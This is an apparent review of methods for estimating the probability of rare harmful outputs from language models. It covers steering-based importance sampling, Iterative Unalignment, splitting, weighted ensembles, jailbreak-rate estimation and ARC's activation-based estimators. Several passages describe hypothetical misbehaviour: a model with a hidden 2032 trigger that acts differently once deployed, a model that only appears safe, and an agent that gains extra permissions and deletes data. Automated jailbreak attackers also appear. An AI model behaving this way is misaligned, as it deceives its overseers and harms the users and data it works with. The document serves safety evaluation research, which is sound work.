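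The method also works for misbehavior in response to innocent questions. Angell and colleagues used 20 leading questions to test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 20 to test for hallucination (making up facts). One question was about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which doesn't exist. For these tests, they found the steering direction by comparing answers with and without the trait, then added it to the activations. A judge model scored each answer for both the trait and coherence, so that gibberish from a heavily steered model wouldn't count. For Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, importance sampling was at least as accurate as naive sampling at every sample size. The advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

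A separate test of the method was less favorable. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, which proposes a competing technique, reports 40 runs on a toxic-story event, each with a budget of 14,336 samples. The event's reference probability was 1.24 in 100,000. About 45% of the stories sampled from the steered proposal were toxic, and the average estimate, 1.67 in 100,000, was within sampling error of the reference. But the standard deviation between runs was 3.72 in 100,000, slightly worse than the roughly 2.94 in 100,000 that naive sampling would have had with the same number of samples.

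The same paper tested the method on StrongREJECT requests to Llama-3.1-8B, where the estimates were 31% too low for disinformation and 44% too low for hate. In both categories, the proposal produced harmful outputs less often than the target did (2.3% against 2.6% for disinformation, and 1.9% against 3.8% for hate). Steering is meant to make harmful outputs more frequent, so these results probably reflect poorly chosen settings more than a limit of the method. They do show that the reduction in samples depends on choosing the settings well.

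### Iterative Unalignment

The search for good settings has to start from some harmful outputs, and there may be none if the behavior occurs once in a hundred million outputs. Yang and colleagues avoid this requirement with a method called *Iterative Unalignment*, which trains the proposal by gradient descent. They start with an exact copy of the target and adjust it with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

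The training signal is a *surrogate*, a score that tends to rise as the rare event becomes more likely and that is informative even when the event doesn't happen. Suppose the event is that a model continues "Once upon a time" with a text containing the token "Sorceress". The surrogate is the average log probability of "Sorceress" across positions, which the copy can increase long before it writes the word. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes important data, Yang and colleagues suggest a surrogate that rewards the delete command. The copy would also produce many attempts that fail for lack of permission. These waste samples but don't bias the estimate, because the judge scores them zero. A surrogate that misses one of the ways the event can happen is more dangerous, because it leads to under-coverage.

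Raising the surrogate without restraint would teach the copy to produce the event in one or two unnatural ways. Each training step therefore also penalizes the copy for departing from the target's token probabilities. The strength of the penalty adjusts itself according to the effective sample size:

1. The copy writes 128 outputs, and the program calculates their importance weights.
2. While fewer than 10% of the outputs show the event, the program aims for an effective sample size of 0.5% of the whole batch. Once the event is more common, it aims for 10% of the outputs that show it.
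3. If the effective sample size is below the target value, the penalty becomes stronger. If it is above, the penalty becomes weaker.
4. A gradient step raises the surrogate minus the penalty, and the cycle repeats 300 times.

Weak fixed penalties let the copy collapse onto a few outputs, while strong ones kept it from producing the event. After training, the tester freezes the copy and draws new outputs with exact weights, so a poor surrogate makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the effective sample size still can't reveal forms of the event that the copy never produces.

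The method was tested on 319 events with probabilities as low as about one in a billion. In most of them, a particular token had to appear within 10, 30 or 50 tokens. These events were chosen because their true probability can be calculated precisely without waiting for the token to appear. For each ordinary output, the calculation adds up the probabilities the model gave the token at every position through its first appearance, or at all positions if it never appears. The average of these sums is μ, and every output contributes to it. With 1,024,000 outputs, the reference value for the rarest 50-token event had a relative error of 0.74%. Naive sampling would need about a hundred billion outputs to estimate a one-in-a-billion probability with a 10% relative error.

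Yang and colleagues measure how many samples a method needs for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the truth. For 50-token outputs from GPT-2 Small and events with probabilities between one in a hundred million and one in ten million, Iterative Unalignment needed about 1,100 samples on average, and naive sampling needed about 92 million. Including the time to train the proposal, Iterative Unalignment took about 37 minutes per event on one GPU, compared with more than 24 days for naive sampling. For events in this probability range, naive sampling took more than 800 times as much computing time at all three output lengths and every level of accuracy shown. For events rarer than one in ten million, 128 samples after training put 95% of the estimates within a factor of about 15 of the truth.

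For more common events, training can take more compute than it saves. The following results are for GPT-2 Small writing three given words in order within ten tokens, again with 95% of estimates within a factor of ten.

| Words | Probability | Samples, naive | Samples, Iterative Unalignment | Saving in computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the, was, and | 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.02× |
| the, was, people | 1 in 9,700 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.4× |
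| a, the, king | 1 in 33,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4× |
| the, was, village | 1 in 174,000 | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6× |
| the, was, connect | 1 in 800,000 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35× |

The two methods suit different ranges of probability. Steering takes little computing to set up and has proved useful down to about one in ten thousand, where Iterative Unalignment would use more computing than it saves in this example. Yang and colleagues did not compare the two directly, because the steering method needs harmful outputs to tune its settings. They trained steering vectors with their own surrogate and penalty, and these gave smaller savings than changing the model's internal weights. The gain from steering may therefore be modest partly because adding a single direction can change only so much.

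It is unclear how far the 800-fold saving would carry over to real safety failures. Of the two models, GPT-2 Small has about 120 million parameters and Gemma-2 has 2.6 billion. On ten-token outputs, Gemma-2 needed about four times as many samples as GPT-2 Small for events of similar rarity. When three words could appear in any order, the proposal had to cover every ordering, and the largest saving in computing time fell from 35-fold to 11-fold.

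The token events also have an almost perfect surrogate, because the score rewards the same token that defines the event. In a small experiment, Yang and colleagues trained a proposal to produce the token "connect", then used it to estimate the probability of events that also required other tokens, or that other tokens could satisfy. The error grew as the event differed more from what the surrogate rewarded. Working instructions for a poison can take many forms that share no particular token, and Yang and colleagues have not tested a surrogate for that kind of event.

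## Can rare outputs be reached in stages, or by interpolating between two models?

Importance sampling needs a second model that produces the harm in all its usual forms. Splitting methods sample only from the target model and approach the rare event through a series of milder events, each common enough to observe.

### Splitting a small probability into stages

Suppose every output y has a score s(y), and the rare event is a score of at least τ. A tester chooses lower thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = τ. Any output that passes one threshold also passes all the lower ones, so

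P(s ≥ τ) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_{K−1}).

Six factors of one in ten multiply to one in a million. The tester estimates them in turn:

1. Draw 1,000 outputs and score them.
2. Set the first threshold at the score that the best 100 reach, and discard the other 900.
3. Make 900 new outputs by slightly changing copies of the survivors, keeping a change only if the result still passes the threshold.
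4. Repeat until at least a tenth of the outputs reach τ, then multiply the shares that passed.

This is adaptive multilevel splitting, which *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applies to a model's activations instead of its text. Engineers call a nearly identical procedure subset simulation. According to *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), engineers have used it for more than two decades to estimate how likely structures are to fail.

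Six sets of outputs take 1,000 + 5 × 900 = 5,500 samples. If the samples in each set were independent, each factor would have a relative standard error of about 9.5%, and the product about 23%. Naive sampling would need more than 18 million outputs to reach the same error. In practice the error is larger, because changed copies of the same survivor resemble each other.

Importance sampling works with a yes-or-no judge, but splitting needs a graded score to identify which of 1,000 harmless outputs came closest to being harmful. If the judge gives every refusal a zero, the scores can't determine which tenth to keep. For the data-deleting agent that Yang and colleagues consider, a useful score would have to distinguish between runs in which the agent deleted nothing. A developer could train a model to predict the deletion, but the training data would contain only about one positive example per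 1/μ ordinary runs, which is the original problem. The language-model versions of splitting differ mainly in where they get their score.

### Weighted ensemble sampling

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* applies the idea to unfinished outputs, using a 1996 technique for simulating how proteins bind to each other. Suppose a program has started 100 stories, each with a weight of 0.01, and at a checkpoint two have turned dark. The program puts those two in one bin and the other 98 in another. It then replaces the stories in each bin with 50 random copies drawn from that bin, and divides the bin's total weight equally among them. The 50 dark stories now weigh 0.0004 each and the 50 ordinary ones 0.0196 each.

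The unaltered model then continues every copy with fresh random tokens. If five of the dark stories end toxic and none of the ordinary ones do, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002. Without the copying, two dark stories, each with a 10% chance of ending toxic, would have produced a toxic ending in about one run in five.

The estimate is unbiased however the program groups the stories, because copying never changes a bin's total weight. Poor grouping only makes the estimate noisier. Ideally, each bin would hold stories with a similar chance of becoming toxic. A toxicity classifier predicts this poorly early on, because it scores only the text written so far, and a story's first few words are rarely toxic. The experimenters therefore grouped stories by similarity of the model's activations at first, and switched to the classifier's score at the eighth checkpoint.

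They tested several groupings on the same toxic-story event as the steered proposal, with the same number of runs and samples. The estimates below are per 100,000, and the reference value is 1.24. The last column gives the number of naive samples that one weighted-ensemble sample replaces.

| Grouping of unfinished stories | Average estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Naive samples replaced |
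|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.14 | 7.00 | 0.18 |
| Toxicity score throughout | 1.86 | 4.79 | 0.38 |
| Layer 3 activations, then score | 1.19 | 2.93 | 1.01 |
| Layer 3 and final-layer activations, then score | 1.25 | 2.07 | 2.02 |
| Layer 4 activations averaged over tokens, then score | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.16 |

Grouping by toxicity throughout made 97% of the final stories toxic, yet it did worse than naive sampling, probably because most of those stories descended from a few early openings. The best grouping only halved the number of samples needed, and the standard deviation of its estimate was still larger than the probability being estimated. The experimenters also picked these activation-based groupings from a larger set they tried, so even the twofold gain may be somewhat overstated.

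On StrongREJECT requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per run, weighted ensemble sampling's average estimates were 14% too low for disinformation, 16% too low for hate and 26% too high for illegal goods. The steered proposals of Angell and colleagues missed by more in all three categories, and by 129% for illegal goods. But these behaviors were common enough to measure by naive sampling, with rates of 2.6% for disinformation, 3.8% for hate and 0.25% for illegal goods. Naive sampling with 1,024 answers would have a standard error of about 0.50 percentage points for disinformation and 0.60 for hate, while the weighted ensemble runs varied by 0.52 and 0.76. Weighted ensemble sampling varied less than naive sampling would only for illegal goods, the rarest of the three, at 0.07 points against 0.16. Five runs per category give only a rough idea of the variation, but the method seems to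 have saved few or no samples on the two more common behaviors.

Weighted ensemble sampling has its clearest advantage when the definition of harm changes. In the test with the lowered toxicity threshold, its estimates stayed within about 2% of the reference with each of the three activation-based groupings, while the steered proposal's estimate was 58% too low. All the stories in weighted ensemble sampling come from the original model, so the sample still includes milder toxic stories.

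The method works best with access to activations. People without that access could group by the judge's score alone, which came within 32% to 61% of the reference values on the Llama requests but did worse than naive sampling on the toxic stories.

The score can instead be learned. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) trains functions to rate how promising an unfinished output is, aiming to make partial outputs resemble the openings of completed rare ones. Yang and colleagues point out that, for a yes-or-no event, this training needs examples of the event. In the Llama test, the method's estimate for illegal goods was zero in all five runs.

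### Sampling from a tilted distribution

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* describes a method that works on complete outputs and replaces thresholds with gradually increasing pressure toward high scores. For a pressure b, the tilted distribution is

p_b(y | x) = p(y | x) × exp(b × s(y)) / Z(b),

where Z(b) makes the probabilities add up to one. At b = 0 this is the original model. At b = 1, an output that scores five points higher than another becomes e⁵, or about 148, times more probable relative to it.

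A model can't write from this distribution token by token, because the score depends on the finished text. The researchers instead revise one text over and over, with a technique from chemistry called transition path sampling:

1. Cut the text at a random point.
2. Have the original model write a new ending.
3. Accept the new text if its score is at least as high. If the score is lower, accept it with probability exp(b × (new score − old score)), and otherwise keep the old text.

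After enough steps, the texts follow the tilted distribution. The researchers raise b through ten values, so that each stage starts from texts close to its target distribution. A statistical method, the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio (MBAR), then combines the texts from all stages with ordinary samples. It estimates the unknown values of Z(b) all at once and weights each text to undo the tilting.

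These weights depend only on the score, because the model's probabilities cancel out. A tester therefore needs only a service that can continue a partly written answer, not token probabilities.

The researchers tested the staged method on TinyStories-8M, a model that writes children's stories, using two scores. The first was the automated readability index, which rises with the length of words and sentences. A value of 1 corresponds to a reader aged five or six, and 14 to a university student. The second was the log probability of the whole text. For each score, the researchers generated about 400 million tokens by the staged method and about as many by naive sampling. The staged method gave estimates for scores so extreme that 4.2 million ordinary stories contained few or no examples.

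It also found a failure that nobody would have thought to look for. Some of the hardest texts to read were long repetitions, such as a character named "Trurururu" whose name ran on for dozens of syllables. The model gave these a high probability, although nothing like them appears in its training data.

These estimates are hard to check because naive sampling can't supply a reference value that far into the tail. When the researchers compared the full results with those from only half the steps, some tail estimates differed by almost their own size. They conclude that the extreme values are probably right to an order of magnitude. They also acknowledge that a property that is zero for nearly all outputs would need a smoother substitute score.

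Yang and colleagues tried the method on their ten-token events for GPT-2 Small, using the surrogate from Iterative Unalignment as the score. Each estimate used 128,000 outputs and took about 1.4 times as much compute as Iterative Unalignment.

| Token | True probability | Tilted sampling | Iterative Unalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| mere | 6.2 in 10,000 | 6.0 in 10,000 | 6.2 in 10,000 |
| atten | 1.1 in 100,000 | 0.7 in 100,000 | 0.7 in 100,000 |
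| iminary | 1.8 in a million | 0 | 2.4 in a million |
| sembly | 1.2 in ten million | 0 | 0.9 in ten million |
| soDeliveryDate | 1.4 in a hundred million | 0 | 1.3 in a hundred million |

Tilted sampling found no instances of any event rarer than about one in 100,000, and the standard convergence check did not detect the failure. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the method's small steps. Rewriting the end of an output rarely leads to an isolated kind of output, and a chain that never reaches one can still look stable.

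The settings may partly explain this result. The pressure stopped at b = 1 for every event, without tuning, and even for "mere" it raised the share of hits only from 0.06% to 0.10%. Stronger pressure might have reached some of the rarer tokens, but a tester who didn't already know the answer would have had no obvious reason to try it.

### Subset simulation over prompts

Eshra and colleagues search for rare prompts in stages. Their method, RARETRAP, only needs to send prompts and read replies, so it works on closed commercial models. It begins with 200 random numbers from a normal distribution. A fixed formula converts these into 40 points in a small helper model's token embedding space, and the token nearest to each point becomes part of the prompt. After each stage, the method makes new candidates by slightly changing the 200 numbers behind each surviving prompt.

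The behaviors are ones with an obvious graded score: answers that run on for too long, and answers that repeat themselves. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the target was an answer of at least 20,000 tokens. The best tenth of the first 1,000 prompts produced at least 878 tokens. Among prompts that passed this threshold, the best tenth reached 1,719, and the best tenth of the next set reached 8,118. In the last set, 33.5% reached 20,000. The estimate is therefore

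0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335,

or about one prompt in 3,000. It took 3,700 prompts, among which naive sampling would have found one such answer on average. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort was more prone to the problem, at 1.3%. In nearly all of its longest answers, hidden reasoning used up the whole token allowance and the user would have received no text at all.

For four combinations of model and behavior, Eshra and colleagues compared five runs of RARETRAP with naive sampling, and the average estimate fell inside the 95% interval each time. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these comparisons cover. They also warn that tied scores can bias the estimates. Ties would be a much bigger problem for a harmfulness judge with only five possible scores than for a count of tokens.

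The probabilities are for artificial prompts, made of tokens that happen to lie near random points, so they don't predict what a model's users will see. They also depend on the helper model used: for Qwen3.8-27B, the estimated chance of a repetitive answer was 5% with one helper and 0.09% with another. The method can still compare models if the helper stays the same. In one such comparison, over-long answers ranged from 0.4% of prompts for Qwen3-14B to all 200 prompts tried on Phi-4-reasoning.

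### Learning the score from known failures

To score failures that have no natural scale, Wang and colleagues convert each input or answer into a list of numbers taken from a neural network and measure how close it lies to a collection of known failures. They call this measure a ruler.

They first tested it on a handwritten-digit classifier, using 100 images with random distortions. The reference failure rates, measured from a million distortions of each image, averaged 0.403%. A conventional version of subset simulation gave 0.96%, more than twice that. The best rulers gave estimates between 0.402% and 0.403%, with an average error 400 to 500 times smaller than the conventional version's.

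The language-model test concerns a large population of users, of whom a small share η are attackers. An automated attacker spent up to 20 turns rewording requests to get past the safeguards of Llama-3.1-8B, and the safety classifier Llama Guard judged the answers. The ruler was a single direction in the classifier's own activations. High values on it don't coincide exactly with jailbreaks, so Wang and colleagues correct the result with labeled examples:

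P(jailbreak) = P(high ruler value) × precision / recall.

Precision is the share of high-valued answers that are jailbreaks, and recall is the share of jailbreaks that have high values. If 0.010% of answers have high values, precision is 90%, and recall is 75%, the corrected estimate is 0.012%.

The corrected estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, but the reference values were themselves uncertain by about 28%, so the test can't establish accuracy that fine. The attacks also succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, which a few hundred attempts can measure. The jailbreaks were rare only because Wang and colleagues multiplied those rates by a share of attackers as low as one in a thousand. The test therefore doesn't show that the method can find a jailbreak that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts.

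The correction is also specific to one style of attack. On jailbreaks made with a different technique, the error was about 42%. It fell to 2.9% after Wang and colleagues remeasured precision and recall on the new attacks. A tester facing a truly rare failure would have few labeled examples for remeasuring them.

As with importance sampling, the result is more likely to be far too low than far too high. Wang and colleagues prove that if the individual stages don't overestimate on average, the chance of a tenfold overestimate at one or more stages is still at most one in ten, so the tester can decide partway through when to stop.

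### Logit Path Extrapolation

*Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri, 2026) varies the model itself, so it doesn't need a graded score. The method blends the original model with a less safe variant, which developers usually have, such as a version with less safety training. It then measures harmful compliance in blends where such compliance is common and extrapolates the trend to the original model.

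The blending happens in the logits, before softmax turns them into probabilities:

blended logits = α × original logits + (1 − α) × variant logits.

At α = 1 the blend is the original model, and at α = 0 it is the variant. Both models read the text so far, the program draws a token from the blend, and the process repeats. For each prompt, the full procedure is:

1. Start at α = 0.95 and move toward the variant in steps of 0.05, sampling ten answers at each step, until at least half of them comply.
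2. Go back toward the original model, sampling between 13 and 100 answers at each step, until none comply.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate.
4. Read off the line's value at α = 1.

Suppose the blends comply 40% of the time at α = 0.5, 10% at 0.6 and 2.5% at 0.7. Each increase of 0.1 divides the rate by four. If this pattern continues for three more steps, the rate at the original model is 2.5% / 64, or about 0.04%. This estimate doesn't require observing an event that rare, and the judge only has to give yes-or-no labels.

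Pernice and Aranguri tested this on Qwen 3 4B and a variant with the activation direction associated with refusing removed. They sampled 100,000 reference answers to each of 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. They kept the requests that the model never complied with in 100 answers, and split them by whether it complied at least once in 100,000. The task was to tell the two groups apart using far fewer samples. Logit Path Extrapolation did this as well as naive sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers.

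The measure of success was AUROC, the chance that a random request from the complying group receives a higher estimate than a random request from the other group. AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so it would be the same if every estimate were a hundred times too high. The 30-fold saving therefore applies to sorting prompts by risk, and is little evidence that any single probability is accurate.

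Naive sampling does badly at sorting requests by their compliance rates. With a thousand samples, most requests with a true rate of one in 10,000 produce no compliance, so they tie with requests that never produce any, whereas a fitted line gives almost every request its own value. Pernice and Aranguri also report doing better than importance sampling, but they used the altered model directly as the proposal, without the adjustments that Angell and colleagues make to stabilize the weights.

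The straight line is an empirical pattern, and Pernice and Aranguri warn that it may not hold in other settings. In the example with rates of 40%, 10% and 2.5%, suppose that beyond α = 0.7 each step divided the rate by ten instead of four. The true probability would be 0.0025%, and the line's estimate would be about 16 times too high. More samples at the points used to fit the line would make the fit more precise but would not correct this error.

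The fitted line can also underestimate the target's rate, for the same reason that importance sampling can. In the phishing example, the target usually gave a warning before complying, while the altered copy almost never did. If a tester blended whole answers from these two models, nearly all the compliance in the measurable range would come without a warning, and that kind becomes rare quickly as α rises. Compliance with a warning would become more common than compliance without one only above about α = 0.86, where the total rate is already near 0.01%. A line fitted to rates above 1% would give an estimate of about 0.002% for the target, a fifth of the true 0.01%. Blending token by token may bend the curve differently, but the samples that would reveal the bend are again too rare to observe.

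The method needs only a pass or a fail, so Pernice and Aranguri propose using it on whole testing pipelines, such as an automated attacker that holds a long conversation with the model. The tester would run the pipeline on each blend and extend the line in the same way. Their published results come from one model with four billion parameters and cover single answers to fixed prompts.

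## Can a rare probability be estimated from a model's activations?

Every method so far has to produce the failure somewhere, whether in a proposal model, in a late stage of splitting or in a blend with a less safe variant. They therefore can't measure a failure that nobody knows how to trigger. The Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI alignment, is looking for a method that derives a failure's probability from the model's internal calculations, without needing an example of the failure.

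### Failures that nobody can trigger

Hilton's (2025) talk *Low probability estimation* illustrates the limits of testing with a model that checks every input for signs that the year is 2032. The model behaves as intended until it finds them, then does something completely different. To trigger the failure, testers would have to write convincing newspaper articles from 2032, and a capable model might detect inconsistencies in them. Adversarial training, in which a red team searches for inputs that cause a failure and developers train the model on them, can't help with inputs the red team never finds.

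The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) proposes estimating rare probabilities from the model's structure. Suppose a detector flags an action as catastrophic only if 20 internal quantities are all large, and each is large for one input in a hundred. If the quantities are independent, the probability that all 20 are large is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. No feasible number of samples would contain such a case, but a few thousand would be enough to estimate how often each quantity is large.

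The tester has to choose a distribution of inputs but doesn't have to find the dangerous one. In the 2032 example, testers who can't guess the next president's name could fill in names and other details at random. Perhaps one article in a billion would be convincing, and the estimate would have to account for the model's response to it. Even a rough estimate could be useful, because a safe model and one that only appears safe should have very different probabilities of catastrophic action. The model that only appears safe would occasionally misclassify a test as a real opportunity to cause harm, while the safe model would take a complex catastrophic action only by accident.

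In cryptography, estimating the probability of an event can be easier than finding an example of it. The hash function SHA-256 turns any input into a 256-bit string that looks random. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen string, but it is easy to estimate that a random input will produce it with a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

### The single-token task

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested the idea in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, the founding experiment on this problem. They replaced the catastrophe with something easy to define: a particular token receives the highest logit. For a distribution D of inputs and a target token t, the task is to estimate

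μ = P(logit of t > logit of every other token), for x drawn from D.

The model uses greedy decoding, so all the randomness comes from the input. μ therefore measures the rarity of prompts that produce the output, whereas an elicitation probability measures the rarity of the output itself.

The base models were very small transformers with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and Python code. Wu and Hilton built eight input distributions, including random hexadecimal characters, random English words and capital letters after "He screamed:". The inputs were 21 to 34 tokens long. They drew each token independently, so most inputs read as gibberish.

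The reference probabilities came from running each model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution. The test used up to 256 target tokens per model and distribution, with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method had a budget of about 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the model. At that budget, naive sampling would produce an average of 0.66 hits for the most common of these tokens and 0.00007 for the rarest.

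### Two methods that search the inputs

Two of the methods apply importance sampling to prompts, drawing inputs that favor the target token.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) makes some tokens more common at each position. It uses the gradient of the target's logit, which approximates how much that logit would change if a different token stood at that position. The new distribution at position i is

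qᵢ(token) ∝ pᵢ(token) × exp(sᵢ(token)/T),

where pᵢ is the original distribution, sᵢ is the average gradient for that token, and T controls how strongly the method favors helpful tokens. The gradients depend on the inputs and the inputs on the gradients, so the method updates both over 256 batches. It still draws each token independently. If the target wins only when the last two input tokens are the same, ITGIS can't learn to make them match.

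Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) can estimate a rare probability because it scores the whole input by the target's logit. It starts from a random input and repeatedly replaces one token, using the gradient to suggest a replacement and a random rule to accept or reject it. Wu and Hilton adapted the replacement step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding jailbreaks. In general, any red-teaming method can become an estimator in this way if the tester can calculate the importance weights.

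Both methods must actually find inputs on which the target wins. If they find none, their estimate is zero.

### Quadratic logit decomposition

The other two methods fit a distribution to the model's activations or logits and extrapolate into its tail. The simpler one fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. It did little better than a constant guess, and Hilton explains that a normal distribution fitted to typical inputs describes the tails poorly.

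The better method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits each activation into two parts and recombines them:

1. Run the model on n = 65,536 random inputs. For each one, record the final activation, a list of 512 numbers that a fixed matrix turns into logits.
2. *Whiten* the activations: shift and rescale them, and mix their coordinates, so that every coordinate has mean zero and variance one and no two are correlated.
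3. Find the shortest whitened activation for which the target token would win, and take its direction. If activations followed a normal distribution, this would be the least unusual way to produce the token.
4. Split each of the n activations into a part *a* along this direction and a remainder *b*.
5. Combine every *a* with every *b*, which gives n², or about 4.3 billion, synthetic activations. The estimate is the share of these for which the target wins.

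Suppose the model outputs the target only if *a* and *b* are both extreme, and each is independently extreme in one of every 10,000 inputs. The true probability is then one in 100 million. Among 65,536 inputs, about 6.6 have an extreme *a* and about 6.6 have an extreme *b*, but almost certainly none has both. Pairing every *a* with every *b* gives 4.3 billion synthetic combinations, of which about 43 have both extreme, and this matches the true probability.

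For any given *b*, the values of *a* for which the target token ranks first form a single interval, so the program can sort the *a* parts once and look up how many fall inside, instead of checking all 4.3 billion combinations. It can also reuse the same 65,536 activations for every target token, while ITGIS and MHIS need a new search for each.

The reduction in samples depends on how evenly the two parts contribute. In an idealized case with normally distributed parts, estimating the probability of a one-in-a-billion event takes about 32,000 samples if both parts contribute equally and 100,000 if one counts twice as much as the other. If one part alone decides the outcome, the estimate takes a billion samples, as many as naive sampling.

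### Which method came closest?

Ordinary squared error is useless for comparing estimates this small. If the true probability is one in a billion, an estimate of one in a million is a thousand times too high, but the squared error is about 10⁻¹². Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio r between the true probability and the estimate:

loss = r − ln r − 1.

A perfect estimate has a loss of zero. The loss is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster who is uncertain gets the lowest expected loss by reporting an honest expected value. These are the averages over the eight distributions:

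| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal curve fitted to the logit gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best at every model size, with ITGIS ahead on the smallest model and MHIS ahead on the larger two, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. MHIS's loss of 1.48 is equivalent to every estimate being 3.8 times too low, or every estimate being 11 times too high. The best constant guess had a loss of 2.62, equivalent to every estimate being 5.3 times too low or every estimate being 36 times too high.

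The ranking of the methods varied with the type of input. In the four-layer model, QLD beat MHIS on random Spanish tokens (1.77 against 2.19), but on hexadecimal characters it was hardly better than a constant (2.43 against 2.48). QLD improved when given many more samples, but it levelled off while still worse than importance sampling. More samples would eventually correct for uneven splits, so this limit must come from the assumption that *a* and *b* are independent.

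The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* adds that stronger sampling methods, such as twisted sequential Monte Carlo, might have done better than ITGIS and MHIS. The center didn't try them because it is more interested in methods that use activations. A developer could train a model to reduce its estimated failure rate. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training on the failures the sampling finds, but training with an estimate from activations would also work on failures that nobody has found.

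Before scoring, Wu and Hilton passed each method's estimates through a curve of the form ax^c + b, fitted to the known probabilities of the other target tokens. A real test couldn't include this step, because the tester would have no known probabilities to fit the curve to. They used the curve because the Itakura–Saito loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, which the importance sampling methods often gave. The curve replaces zeros with a small positive number and also corrects consistent biases, such as estimates that are always ten times too high.

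### Uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Nikita Parulekar and Anqi Liu address the problems with both the independence assumption and the scoring.

Whitening makes *a* and *b* uncorrelated, but not necessarily independent. Suppose one activation in 10,000 is extreme in both parts, each with a random sign, and no activation is extreme in only one. The signs cancel out, so the correlation is zero. Both parts are extreme and positive in one activation in 40,000. QLD would multiply the probabilities that each part is extreme and positive, both one in 20,000, and get one in 400 million, which is 10,000 times too low. If each part were extreme just as often but never at the same time as the other, QLD would give the same estimate for an impossible event. In the experiments, QLD mostly overestimated, and by more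 for rarer events.

Parulekar and Liu replace the recombination with splitting among activations. The score is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so the target is the most likely token when the score is above zero. The method starts with 2,000 activations from real inputs. Each stage keeps the 40% with the highest scores, which sets a threshold, and copies them back up to 2,000. It then tries 900 small random moves on each copy, rejecting any that would take the score below the threshold. Because each stage keeps 40%, estimating the probability of a one-in-a-billion event takes about 23 stages.

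Without a further constraint, the moves would drift to activations that no input produces. The method therefore also uses a *prior*, a formula for how common each activation is, and accepts moves in proportion to it. Parulekar and Liu model each whitened coordinate as an independent Student-t variable, whose distribution is bell-shaped but has heavier tails than a normal distribution. They acknowledge that this still assumes independence, though the assumption is explicit and a tester can change it.

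The estimates can depend strongly on the choice of prior. For 12 target tokens with hexadecimal inputs on the two-layer model, a normal prior gave estimates at least a thousand times too low for 11 of them. The default prior gave estimates that low for one token, and a prior in which all coordinates become extreme together gave none that low. A tester would have to choose among these priors without knowing the true probabilities. Even with a better prior, some of the activations the sampler reaches may not correspond to any possible text.

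### When underestimates cost more

Parulekar and Liu also replaced the loss. For a true probability μ and an estimate m, theirs is

loss = μ^(α−2) × ∫ (t − μ)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from μ to m.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, so no fitted curve is necessary. The exponent α sets the relative cost of errors in each direction. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low costs the same as one ten times too high. At α = 2 with ε = 0, the formula becomes the Itakura–Saito loss, which punishes underestimates far more. With ε = 0, the penalties are:

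| Estimate | α = 1.5 | α = 2 (Itakura–Saito) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 100 times too high | 16.2 | 3.6 |
| 100 times too low | 16.2 | 94.4 |

Parulekar and Liu compared activation splitting with QLD, ITGIS and MHIS on the same benchmark, after correcting an error in the public code for QLD that had made it look worse. These are the average losses:

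| Layers | α | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | Activation splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 | 2 | 312,000 | 83,800 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 | 2 | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,020 | 20,500 |
| 4 | 2 | 279,000 | 538,000 | 857 | 4,550 |

When overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, activation splitting does best on the one- and four-layer models and about as well as QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates are penalized more heavily, QLD does best at every size, because its estimates are usually too high. A team deciding whether a catastrophic behavior is rare enough to release a model might therefore prefer QLD, while a team that can't investigate many false alarms might prefer splitting. Calling either method more accurate would be misleading without stating how heavily each kind of error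 is penalized.

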